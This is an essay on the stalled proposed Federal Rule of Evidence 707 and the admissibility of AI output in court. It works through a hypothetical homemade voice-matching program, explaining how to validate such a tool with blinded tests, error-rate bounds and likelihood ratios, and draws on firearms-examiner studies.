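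A party can authenticate a computer's output under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process behind it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the result accurate, whereas under Rule 702 the judge has to be persuaded. Rule 902(13) makes authentication easier still, because a written certificate from a qualified person can replace the witness. The committee explained in its note to that rule that the certificate establishes only that the output came from the computer, and that the opponent may still object that the information is unreliable.

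It is hard to find a rule that supports that objection. In a May memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee as its reporter, wrote that no federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable. The rules single out hearsay and expert testimony for special reliability requirements, and a program's output can fall outside both categories.

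A proponent may need little foundation, as *United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows. A woman whose mail had gone missing tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by mailing it to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed it to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's address. Gafford argued that she could not explain how the device worked, but the Eighth Circuit found her testimony sufficient under Rule 901(b)(9). Capra comments that this foundation is sufficient only under that rule's low standard.

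The result may well have been right, since many people use AirTags and would notice if they often pointed to the wrong street. But when a program has only one user, a single successful trial is almost no evidence that it works. A voice program that is wrong 30% of the time will pass one test 70% of the time, and three tests in a row about a third of the time.

Some judges demand more. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted and decrypted. Their only evidence about the process was a certificate that the files came from an electronic storage medium, and they disclaimed any technical knowledge of the decryption. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without more evidence that they were accurate. Capra thinks relying on rulings like this is risky, because arguably the judge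 used an authenticity rule to decide a question of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, recounts calls to repeal the rule because it mixes authenticity with reliability. Capra agreed that the rule's text mixes them, but advised against repeal because it might disrupt the authentication of simpler machine evidence.

The Justice Department argued that existing rules are enough for judges, including Rule 611(a), which lets them control how parties question witnesses and present evidence. Capra had earlier found 25 kinds of action that judges took under Rule 611(a), and excluding unreliable evidence was not among them. He also doesn't think Rule 403 would help. Several federal appeals courts have held that a judge weighing evidence under that rule must assume the evidence is true. The judge would then have to assume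 that the voices match, which makes the printout look very valuable. Judge McCullough relied partly on Washington's version of Rule 403 in *Puloka*, but a federal judge who accepted Capra's reading could not exclude a printout just because he doubted it.

The federal hearsay rule does not cover the program's "match," although it would normally exclude much the same statement from a person. Federal law defines hearsay as a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. If a friend had listened to the call and said, "That's your partner," the owner normally could not repeat the remark in court to prove who called. Furman adds that the law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

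### Two drafts of Rule 707

In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. It would have applied the four conditions of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert, whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Of the 59 written comments, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee then rewrote the draft, and Furman included the new version in his report of 17 May 2026.

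| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | "A product of artificial intelligence" |
| Reliability conditions | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out the same four conditions |
| Expert | No requirement in the text | Ordinarily required to establish admissibility |
| Other proof | No limit in the text | Only in exceptional circumstances |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts a judge may accept without proof under Rule 201 |
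| Notice to the opponent | Only in the committee's note | A condition of admission |

Many lawyers had read "machine-generated" as covering faxes and emails. Capra thought this concern was exaggerated, since the draft covered only output equivalent to expert testimony, but he recommended a narrower term anyway. The redraft uses the definition of artificial intelligence in the federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans define.

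This wording may let the makers of the crudest tools argue that the rule doesn't apply to them. The owner of the program that prints "match" when two voices have an average pitch within five hertz of each other could say that it does arithmetic and is not AI, because nobody trained it on anything. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who had the original idea for the rule, warned that judges might read the term as excluding ordinary software, such as the programs that calculate blood alcohol. The definition probably covers the pitch program, because "match" is a kind of prediction, but the question would not have arisen under the August text. Lawyers could also argue over whether a conventional program's output counts as "a product of artificial intelligence" if an AI assistant wrote the code.

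The committee considered requiring an expert in every case, and even requiring the expert to testify at trial, but preferred a presumption that would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. The shop owner could hardly use this exception. No outsider has studied his program, and if he tested it himself, someone would have to answer questions about how he chose the recordings. If he paid a laboratory to test it, the laboratory's scientist could serve as his expert, and he would not need the exception.

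Even under the presumption, the jury might never see the expert. Roth noted that the word "provide" in the redraft seemed to allow an affidavit instead of live testimony. The engineer could satisfy the judge before trial, and the owner could then show the jury the printout without the engineer testifying. The committee suggests that judges then consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error, but jurors still would not learn from this how often the program errs. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, thought the problem serious enough for separate discussion. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* urged the committee to ask whether anyone can meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

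The proponent would have to give reasonable notice, so that the other side "has a fair opportunity to meet" the evidence. An opponent facing a well-known commercial product might need only enough time to read published studies. The owner's program has no published studies, so a fair opportunity should include enough time to collect suitable recordings and run a test. Roth wanted an exception to the notice requirement for good cause, because a party may discover only during the trial that it needs an expert.

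### The five considerations in the committee's note

The committee's note to the redraft lists five things a judge would usually consider. Two were already in the note to the earlier draft, and the other three closely follow suggestions from Roth and another commenter.

A judge would look at the inputs, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case. The shop owner's program probably relies on a speech model that somebody else trained, and he may have no way to find out what data it was trained on. If the model learned mainly from speakers without the partner's accent, it might score any two men who share that accent as alike. The owner's own audio matters too, since four seconds of shouting may contain too little speech for any program to analyze.

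Another consideration is whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case, a phrase the committee does not define. A test on calm voicemails would not be similar enough if the case involves an angry call on a bad line, and the owner does not yet have even that test. He could meet this requirement with a well-designed test on recordings whose speakers he knows.

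The judge would also review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An owner who spent a weekend rewriting his program may have saved only the last version. Suppose he tried ten versions, each with a 5% chance of falsely printing "match", and their errors were independent. The chance that at least one of them printed "match" for an innocent partner is

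1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

In reality the versions would share code and tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure would be lower, but without records the partner can't estimate how much lower. If the owner had used a chatbot instead, he should at least have kept his exact request, the answer and the model's version.

The next considerations are independent evaluation and access to the system for the opponent and outside evaluators. Nobody independent has evaluated the owner's program, but he can offer better access than a software company with trade secrets because he can hand over a copy. A person who relied on a chatbot cannot do this. Providing a copy should count in the owner's favour only if it works, with the same libraries and settings that he used.

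Finally, the judge would ask whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose. The owner can disclose his code, his settings and his instructions to the coding assistant, though he may not understand them. Makers sometimes resist disclosure by arguing that their code is secret, but that argument is weak for a program with no market.

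The committee does not rank these considerations, which could mislead a judge about a homemade tool. The owner could keep perfect records, give the partner a working copy and disclose all the code without anyone knowing how often the program is wrong. Only validation in similar circumstances shows the error rate, so a judge should not let strength on the other considerations make up for missing validation.

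### A program that nobody can explain

The committee advises that if nobody can explain how a process reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown its method to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. In its earlier note, the committee did not say that an expert must explain the training.

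Many voice-comparison programs would need this exception. Training a neural network sets a great many numerical weights, and an engineer can describe the training in detail without being able to say why two particular recordings got a high score.

Capra's memo includes extracts from legal scholars on both sides of the question. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argued in 2024 that admitting a neural network's conclusion means accepting a result without confirming the method, which *Daubert* forbids. They describe an image program that seemed to have learned to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only in the horse pictures. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argued in 2025 that good independent tests could replace an explanation. They quote the AI scholars Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes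 with a detailed account of its safety, or one that has flown safely 100 times but has no such account.

The horse program is a good argument for explanations, because a test on more pictures from the same collection would have found few errors. A voice program might similarly learn to recognise the phone if both recordings in every same-speaker training pair came from the same phone. An engineer who understood the program might notice this, but a test that used different phones would expose the fault even if nobody understood the program.

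An explanation alone is also a poor guide to a program's accuracy. Anyone can explain the five-hertz program to a jury in a minute, but it is still nearly useless. The committee's presumption therefore makes sense for an untested program, because the judge has no other way to assess its accuracy, and the exception is right for a well-tested one.

The committee does not define a "low rate of error", and a rate that seems low can still leave a lot of doubt. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a match has a likelihood ratio of 90. If the other evidence leaves the partner and 100 other people as equally likely callers, the match raises the odds that he made the call to 90 to 100, a probability of about 47%. A judge could reasonably admit that match, as long as the jury hears both rates.

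### Whether courts need the rule

The commenters disagreed about whether parties offer AI conclusions without experts. The Justice Department saw only a handful of anecdotal cases and some theoretical papers. In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearings, a witness reported that a search of the case law found no attempt to offer generative AI conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that prosecutors often call police officers who have learned to use a tool but don't know how it works. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see such evidence. She distinguished copying a phone's contents with Cellebrite, an extraction product, from feeding them to an AI tool that infers relationships between people. The copying may not need an expert, but an expert would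 normally make those inferences.

Both accounts could be accurate. A search of published opinions misses evidence that nobody challenged, and a defence lawyer with no clear rule to invoke may not object. A search for generative AI would also miss cases about facial recognition. Still, there are few published examples. Capra refers to facial recognition cases in his earlier memos, but the recent decisions in his May memo are less directly relevant. *Gafford* concerned a tracking device and *Gogic* a set of decrypted messages. The third, *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), was a lawsuit over an arrest based on a false facial recognition match, and the judge decided only that the claim could proceed. The lack of past cases involving homemade tools is weak evidence about the future, because until recently few litigants could build them.

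Lawyers also complained that the August draft was too broad, worrying that it would cover dashcam videos, fetal heart monitors and truck drivers' electronic logs. Capra answered that a dashcam records events and gives no expert opinion. Almost nobody liked the exemption for simple scientific instruments. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, noted that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's own examples, isn't a machine-generated device. The redraft addresses most of these complaints, though the Justice Department still objects that many common forensic products combine AI with other technology.

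A stronger criticism was that a rule for evidence without experts would encourage parties to leave experts out. Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) opposed the draft partly on similar grounds. The foundation wanted a higher standard for computer output from a non-expert than for an expert's opinion, because Rule 702 assumes a human witness whom the opponent can cross-examine. Roth replied that parties can already offer such output with no reliability check, so the rule would add an obstacle. She is right about the law, but lawyers who had never thought of offering a printout without an expert might take a rule on the subject as permission. The redraft's presumption makes that mistake less likely.

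The ACLU, the New York City Bar Association and the Innocence Project wanted to require an expert every time. The ACLU argued that nobody can cross-examine a document, and that the documents about a tool often come from the company that sells it. Capra thought a fixed requirement would become outdated as better ways of validating AI appear. He may be right about widely used products that several independent laboratories have tested. The ACLU's position fits homemade tools better, because the only documents about such a tool usually come from its maker, who is a party to the case.

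The Justice Department warned that, under that position, a party might need one expert to vouch for the AI and another to draw the conclusion. The shop owner could need both, because his engineer can explain the software but may know little about how anger changes a voice. The department also worried that parties would fight strategically over tools, since a ruling on one could affect later cases. That concern would matter for an agency's in-house system, but hardly for a program written for a single lawsuit.

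### The draft after October 2026

Neither version of Rule 707 is in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to study the redraft further instead of publishing it for comment. In June its parent body, the Standing Committee, also took no action, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away.

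The committee planned a symposium for its October meeting in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*), with one panel of AI experts and another of practising lawyers, to help it decide whether the rule was needed. The rule's prospects had not improved by early November. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and how to define AI.

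For now, the partner cannot demand that the owner satisfy Rule 707. The partner's lawyer can still argue that the owner is in effect giving expert testimony, and can use the committee's considerations to show the judge what is missing. The judge may find them persuasive, but the owner can answer that they come from a draft nobody has adopted.

### Bellin's alternative: treat the output as hearsay

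Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, although the hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person concluded. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing hearsay framework to decide which ones a court should admit. His argument appears in the abstract of a forthcoming article, which Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

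Under this proposal the shop owner's printout would be hearsay, so he would need an exception. The business records exception would probably not fit, because he ran the program for a lawsuit and not as a regular part of running his shop. He might try Rule 807, the residual exception, which requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. A good validation test could help supply them, but the rule also requires the statement to be more probative than any other evidence he could reasonably obtain on the point. An expert's testimony about the program would usually be more probative than the printout alone, so he would still look for an expert, much as under the redraft.

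The proposal could be stricter for a police laboratory's in-house program. The public records exception does not let prosecutors use the findings of an official investigation against a criminal defendant. They would have to find another exception or call an expert, in which case Rule 702 would apply as usual.

Other exceptions suit software badly because they depend on beliefs about human honesty. Rule 803(1) admits someone's description of an event as they perceive it, partly because the speaker has had no chance to invent a lie. Suppose the owner had connected his program to the shop's phone, and it displayed the partner's name while the caller was still shouting. If the hearsay rule were extended to AI and read literally, this exception would admit the display without any test results, even though answering quickly does not make a program more accurate. Drafters could bar AI statements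 from that exception, but they would still have to decide which of the others make sense for a machine. They would also have to define AI, which is one of the difficulties now holding up Rule 707.

Bellin's approach gives judges a simple starting point. A judge who hears "ChatGPT told me" would exclude the answer unless the proponent found a reason to admit it, without first deciding whether a human giving the same answer would be an expert. For the shop owner's program, however, Rule 707 would lead more directly to the main question of how the program performs on recordings like these.

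State courts have the same gap. Bellin writes that the states have been unable to agree on a solution, so there is no common state rule on the reliability of AI output, though an individual state may have acted alone. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) urged caution about a federal rule because states have historically adopted the federal rules as their own, and one that dated quickly would leave many states with an outdated rule too. Because states tend to follow the federal rules, the federal delay will probably slow them down as well.

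## Designing a test with known answers

The owner could answer most of the partner's objections with a good test on recordings of known speakers. But at every step he can make a choice that improves the result, without lying and often without noticing.

For studies meant to establish foundational validity, PCAST wanted researchers to fix the design and analysis in advance, keep the answers from everyone taking part, and release the data and software. It also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the study, as in drug trials, where a company pays but independent doctors often do the work. A party with little money may have to do much of the testing himself. He should record every step so that the partner, who can't check his motives, can check what he did.

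### Before the test starts

The owner should first write down the question, which is how often the program prints "match" for a short shouted call and a calm voicemail, both when the speaker is the same and when the speakers differ. He could easily end up testing a simpler question. Suppose he gives the program one call and five voicemails, always including one from the caller, and it picks the right voicemail 94% of the time. This doesn't measure false matches, because the program would have picked one of the five even if the caller had not been among them. If he sends a dated plan to the partner's lawyer before the test, the lawyer will be able to see that the question changed. The plan should state the number of pairs, what counts as a mistake, and what happens to recordings that the program can't process.

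Next he freezes the program, including its libraries, its threshold and the way he cleans the audio. Otherwise he may tune it on the recording in dispute. He is sure the partner called, so if an early version prints "no match", he may decide the threshold is too strict and relax it. If he then tests the final version fairly and finds a false positive rate of 5%, that figure is right for new pairs of recordings, but it doesn't apply to the disputed pair, because he changed the program until that pair matched. The version history and a log of every run on the disputed pair would reveal this. He can also send the partner a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. He can't freeze a chatbot that its maker controls, and the chatbot may also answer the same request differently each time.

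The owner has already run the disputed pair, so he can't start with a clean record. The best repair is to have someone who doesn't know the result set a new threshold using other recordings, freeze and test the program, and only then run the disputed pair, once.

### Choosing the recordings

The tester has to know who is speaking in each recording without relying on the program. The safest way is to record volunteers. If the owner uses old messages from the shop's phone and takes the names from caller ID, some names will be wrong, because people share phones. When the program matches two supposedly different callers, he listens again, decides that they are the same person and corrects the label. He may be right, but he never rechecks the labels behind results he likes, so his corrections can only lower the measured error rate. He should settle all labels before the first run and log any later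 change.

The different-speaker pairs should come from the relevant population, which here might be men of about the partner's age with the same accent. Suppose the program wrongly matches 10% of pairs of such men but never matches a man with a woman. If half of the different-speaker pairs are pairs of such men and the other half combine a man and a woman, the overall false positive rate is only 5%.

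A test of firearms examiners shows how large this effect can be. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, analysed a 2023 test from Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider. Examiners compared four questioned bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. Three of them came from one other gun, and between 18% and 20% of examiners wrongly matched each of these to the known gun. The fourth came from a different type of firearm, and only one examiner in 279 matched it. The false positive rate was 19.2% for the three hard bullets and 14.5% for all four. A few more easy bullets would have made the rate much lower. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. To expose easy non-matches in a voice test, the owner should list the sex, age and accent of both speakers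 in every pair and give the error rate for each group.

The recordings also have to match the conditions of the case. Software can imitate a bad phone line, but the volunteers will have to actually shout, because shouting changes people's pitch and the way they form sounds, which software can't reproduce from calm speech. The owner may be tempted to discard the most distorted recordings as unusable, even though the disputed call is just as distorted. If he lists the length and noise level of every recording, including the disputed call and the ones he discarded, the partner can see whether the test recordings are comparable to the call.

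### Keeping test data apart from training data

Leakage occurs when a program's training or tuning draws on information about the test items. The crudest form is testing a program on recordings it was trained on. A less obvious form is testing it on new recordings of the same people. The program may do well because it has learned those voices, but it hasn't been trained on the partner's voice or the caller's. An owner who builds on somebody else's speech model may also cause leakage by downloading test recordings from the websites that supplied the model's training data. If he can't find out what the model was trained on, he can record new volunteers after its release.

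Leakage can also happen through the builder's own choices. Suppose he tries 20 versions on the same ten pairs and reports the best score. Even if every version merely guesses, each has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine pairs right, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so, if they guess independently, is

1 − (1 − 11/1024)²⁰ ≈ 0.19.

He should therefore tune the program on one set of speakers and test it once on another. Lists of the speakers in each set would show any overlap, and a log of every run on the test set would show whether he tested it more than once.

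### Running the test blind and reporting everything

The person who prepares a program's input might have a stake in the answer. If the owner knows that two recordings come from the same man, he may search longer for a clean passage or rerun the pair after a poor score. Some of the examiners who made false matches in the bullet test had assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Scurich and Albright also cite a European study of firearms casework, in which the odds of a second examiner disagreeing with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. The partner's expert or a laboratory could hold the answers and give the owner only numbered files. He could then hand over dated outputs before anyone reveals the answers, to show that he worked blind.

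Finally, he reports every result, because otherwise he could keep testing until he got one that suited him. Suppose the program's actual false positive rate is 10%, and he tests batches of 20 different-speaker pairs until one batch has no errors. Each batch has about a 12% chance of having no errors (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so if he runs up to five batches, he has about a 48% chance of getting one. He could then truthfully say that the program made no mistakes on 20 pairs, without mentioning the other batches. The plan sent in advance would show how many pairs he meant to test, and numbered runs would show which results are missing.

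### How much a small test can show

Suppose the program makes no false matches in *n* independent different-speaker pairs. The owner would like to report an error rate of zero, but a program with a fairly high error rate can pass a short test by luck. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* pairs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

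(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent pairs, no false matches | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same answer, except in very small tests. Only different-speaker pairs count. If the engineer's 60 pairs were half same-speaker and half different-speaker, a test with no false matches would give a bound of 9.5% instead of 4.9%. One false match in 60 different-speaker pairs raises the bound to about 7.7%.

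PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper bound. After a test with no errors in 100 trials, a witness would say that the error rate could be as high as 3%, or 1 in 33. The bound means that if the rate were as high as 3%, a test of 100 trials would produce no errors only about one time in 20. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, which is the same kind of mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy. PCAST itself made this mistake when it wrote that after 25 trials with no errors there was at least a 5% chance that the true rate might be roughly 1 in 9.

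PCAST also said that for a method to be considered reliable, its false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent", and for some uses considerably less. If a judge applied that limit to the upper bound, the owner would need at least 59 independent different-speaker pairs without a single false match. The blog post *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) criticizes the council for barely explaining where the figure came from. PCAST doesn't seem to have applied the limit strictly to upper bounds, because it accepted fingerprint comparison based on two studies with bounds of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 (about 5.6%). In its later addendum, PCAST said that the acceptable error rate depends on context, which is more sensible. A match with a 5% false positive rate can have a likelihood ratio of at most 20, which is weak evidence alone but could matter alongside a witness who saw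 the partner on the phone.

### Why thousands of pairs may be only a few trials

An owner may try to get more pairs by recording each person several times. If he records 20 people ten times each, he has 200 recordings, which form 19,000 different-speaker pairs. With no false matches, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.016% on the false-match rate.

That figure is far too low, because the test includes only 20 people. If the program confuses two of them, it will probably do so in many of the 100 pairs that their recordings form. Testing the same people again also gives little evidence of how well it tells other people apart, even if it never confuses these 20. They form 190 different pairs of people, which would give a bound of 1.6% if the pairs were independent. But the pairs overlap, since each person belongs to 19 of them. At most ten pairs can have nobody in common, and ten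 trials without an error give a bound of 26%. A fair bound lies between 1.6% and 26%.

The remedy is to record more people. With 600 speakers, each in one different-speaker pair, the owner would have 300 independent trials. He would need only half as many speakers if he compared the partner's voicemail with shouted calls from 300 other men in the relevant population. Each trial would still add a new person, and the test would measure how often other men match this particular voicemail. He would still need a separate test of same-speaker pairs to measure sensitivity.

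### Three error rates from one study

Studies of human examiners face the same problems. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports a black-box study by the FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. The researchers mailed bullets and cartridge cases to volunteers, and 173 examiners returned answers. Each comparison involved one questioned item and two items from a known gun, and about a third of the comparisons were true matches. The team chose guns and ammunition that tend to produce difficult comparisons. One group of staff knew the examiners' names, another prepared and scored the items, and the two did not share information about particular items.

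These are the first-round results for bullets, leaving out 73 comparisons without a usable answer:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

Examiners wrongly attributed 20 of the 2,842 different-gun pairs to the same gun, or 0.7%. Under PCAST's rule of counting only conclusive answers, the error rate is 20 out of 981, or 2.0%. If every inconclusive answer counts as a mistake, the rate rises to 66%.

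Scientists disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. According to Scurich and Albright, the firearms examiners' professional association has historically never treated them as errors. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight articles on the subject. Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is a mistake if the items contained enough information for a conclusion, and that a panel of experts or the majority of participants could decide whether they did. Arkes and Koehler replied that an examiner who says the evidence is insufficient has made no claim about the source, so the answer is neither right nor wrong.

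Dror and Scurich point out that an examiner who knows he is being tested has an incentive to call every hard pair inconclusive, because doing so avoids false positives. *The Neglected Error* (2024) makes a similar point about false negatives, which an examiner can avoid by answering "inconclusive" when he would otherwise have eliminated a true match. In the 2023 bullet test, nearly half of the answers on the hard bullets were inconclusive, and the provider scored them as correct because they were the most common response. Excluding them raises the false positive rate on those bullets from 19% to 37% (161 of the remaining 433 answers).

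Swofford and colleagues, at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend publishing the whole table of results, with every type of answer for both kinds of pair, instead of reducing it to an error rate. They point out that a method that always returns "inconclusive" makes no false identifications and no false eliminations, yet is useless. They agree with Arkes and Koehler that an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but say it can be inappropriate if the examiner ignored the method's criteria.

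The bullet results show why this is better. An examiner made an identification in 76.6% of same-gun pairs and 0.70% of different-gun pairs, so its likelihood ratio is

0.766 ÷ 0.00704 ≈ 109.

Using only the conclusive answers gives 0.963 ÷ 0.0204, or about 47. The first figure is the right one for updating the odds from before the examiner looked at the bullets, because it accounts for how often examiners reached no conclusion on each kind of pair. PCAST's rate is still useful as a warning that examiners reached no conclusion on most of the different-gun pairs. The table also shows that an "inconclusive" answer was evidence against a match in this study, which a juror who heard only that answer would probably not guess. Examiners gave it for 20.5% of same-gun pairs and 65.5% of different-gun pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 0.31.

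A homemade program can produce inconclusive results too. Its builder could look at the test results, find that most false matches had scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and declare that range inconclusive. He should set the range in the plan and publish the full table, along with the scores if possible. Morrison, Kaye and colleagues objected to PCAST's procedure because it begins by sorting comparisons into matches and non-matches, although the measurements are almost always continuous. A program that prints "match" for both 0.71 and 0.99 discards a difference that may matter. For a tool that reports likelihood ratios, a tester can use a measure such as Cllr, which penalises misleading ratios more heavily the stronger they are.

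### People who don't finish the test

Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, raise two further problems, the choice of examiners and missing answers. The FBI/Ames volunteers had to belong to the examiners' association and work for an accredited public laboratory. Of the 60 firearms experts whose CVs Khan and Carriquiry found in a legal database, only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. Examiners outside accredited laboratories may well make more mistakes, so the study may understate the error rate of some examiners who testify.

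Khan and Carriquiry also estimate that at least 32% of the people who enrolled in the FBI/Ames study never returned an answer, and that those who took part left about 35% of their assigned bullet comparisons undone across all rounds. This would do little harm if the answers were missing at random. To test what could happen if they weren't, Khan and Carriquiry simulated a similar study in which examiners skipped 87% of the different-gun pairs they would have got wrong. The remaining answers gave a false positive rate of 0.7%, as in the real study, but the rate for all assigned pairs was 3.6%.

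Khan and Carriquiry offer the simulation only as an illustration, so the real rate was not necessarily 3.6%. The FBI later released some of the data, and every false positive came from an examiner with no missing answers, which does not fit the simulation. They also have some real evidence from a study of palm prints, in which examiners employed outside the United States were 18% of participants but made half of the false positives. These examiners were also 14 of the 49 people who left over half of their items blank, when about nine would be expected from their share of participants. Khan and Carriquiry call this evidence weak, but it suggests that the missing answers made the error rate look lower than it was.

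Errors also clustered within a few examiners. Ten of the 173 made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and five of those ten made 15. Assuming that all examiners had the same error rate gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 1.1%, but allowing for differences between them widens it to 0.3% to 1.4%. Speakers can have the same effect in a voice test, because a few people with ordinary voices may cause most of the false matches.

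A program can crash during a test or report that a recording contains too little speech. These failures are probably more common with short, noisy calls, where mistakes are also more likely. The owner should therefore list every pair of recordings he gave the program, including those that produced no answer.

### When a tool leaves the laboratory

Good laboratory results may not carry over to real situations, even for experts without a client. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, co-directs a Canadian project to build a free, open-source tool for detecting evidence created or altered with AI. The tool combines the votes of several detection algorithms. Grossman has tried it twice in real situations, according to The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026), and both times the algorithms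 disagreed too much to be helpful, although the laboratory results had been more encouraging. The team's budget of $700,000 over two years, reported in EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026), is far more than most litigants could spend.

Grossman explained that files change on the way to court. A social media site compresses an image and usually strips its metadata, the hidden information about when and how someone made it. Emailing a file from person to person changes the data further, and by the time someone sues, the original may have disappeared. A detector that does well on original files may depend on details that no longer exist in the copy.

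Two attempts are too few to estimate how often the tool fails. If it failed to reach a useful consensus in only 22% of real cases, it would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The committee also gave no clear answer, which is better than a confident wrong one. The shop owner's program always prints a verdict. Agreement among the committee's algorithms would not prove them right, because algorithms trained on similar fakes can make the same mistake.

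A test could include the missing conditions. The team could take genuine and AI-generated images of known origin, post them on social media, download them, email them several times and run the tool on the copies. The owner could have his volunteers shout into ordinary phones, then record the calls on the device that recorded the threat.

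## Speaker recognition: validating a custom system for one recording

A speaker-recognition program reduces each of two recordings to a set of numbers, scores how well the sets match, and converts the score into a statement about who spoke. The shop owner's program works this way if his coding assistant built it on a published speech model. The conversion, called calibration, uses recordings of known speakers and is reliable only if those recordings resemble the ones in dispute. A voice program may therefore need new test data for almost every case.

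### From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

The threatening call is the questioned recording, because its speaker is in dispute, and the partner's voicemail is the known recording. Someone first cuts out the owner's replies, any long silences, and everything else except the speaker of interest. A neural network then turns each recording into a list of numbers. Engineers call this list an embedding or, in one widely used design, an x-vector. The network's developers trained it on many speakers, so two recordings of one person should produce similar lists.

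A statistical model compares the two lists and produces a score. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) says the score should reflect how typical the voices are as well as how similar. Different men with ordinary voices can sound alike, so similarity between two ordinary voices is weaker evidence that they belong to the same man than similarity between two unusual ones. A program an assistant wrote quickly may well measure only similarity.

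Suppose the owner's 94% is such a score, on a scale that ends at 100. To calibrate it, he runs the program on shouted calls and calm voicemails from known speakers. Scores close to 94 make up 12% of the results for same-speaker pairs and 2% of the results for different-speaker pairs. The likelihood ratio for his score is then

0.12 ÷ 0.02 = 6.

Real systems usually fit a smooth curve to all the scores instead of counting those in a narrow band. A common method, logistic regression, shifts and rescales the scores until the resulting ratios fit the known answers as well as possible.

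Now suppose he calibrates on clear, calm speech and finds scores near 94 in 30% of same-speaker pairs and 0.1% of different-speaker pairs. The same score now has a likelihood ratio of 300, which overstates the strength of the evidence by a factor of 50 for a shouted call.

### Bad lines, short calls and cloned voices

A person's voice varies from one occasion to the next, and so do recording conditions. Morrison and colleagues list vocal effort, emotion, illness and deliberate disguise among the changes in the speaker, and noise, echo, distance from the microphone and compression among the changes in the recording. Differences between two recordings of one person also tend to grow with the time between them, especially over several years, so an old voicemail may be a poor comparison even if it is clear.

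Recording equipment can raise or lower the score. A phone line removes the highest and lowest frequencies, so a program may score the call and the voicemail as different even if the same person is speaking in both. If both came through the same cheap phone, the program may score two strangers as alike.

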